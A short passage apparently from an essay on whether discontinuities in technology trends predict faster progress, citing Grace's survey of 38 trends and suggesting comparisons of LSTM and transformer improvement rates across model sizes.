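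Outside AI, a jump has been a fairly good sign that faster progress would follow. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. After the superconductor of 1987, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. But in six of the 20 trends with a discontinuity of some kind, no sharp change in the growth rate accompanied it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

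The rocket case suggests looking for a method that is behind the leader but improving faster. In AI, that means comparing how quickly methods improve across several model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues made this comparison for the LSTM and the transformer, and it is cheap enough for outsiders to do.
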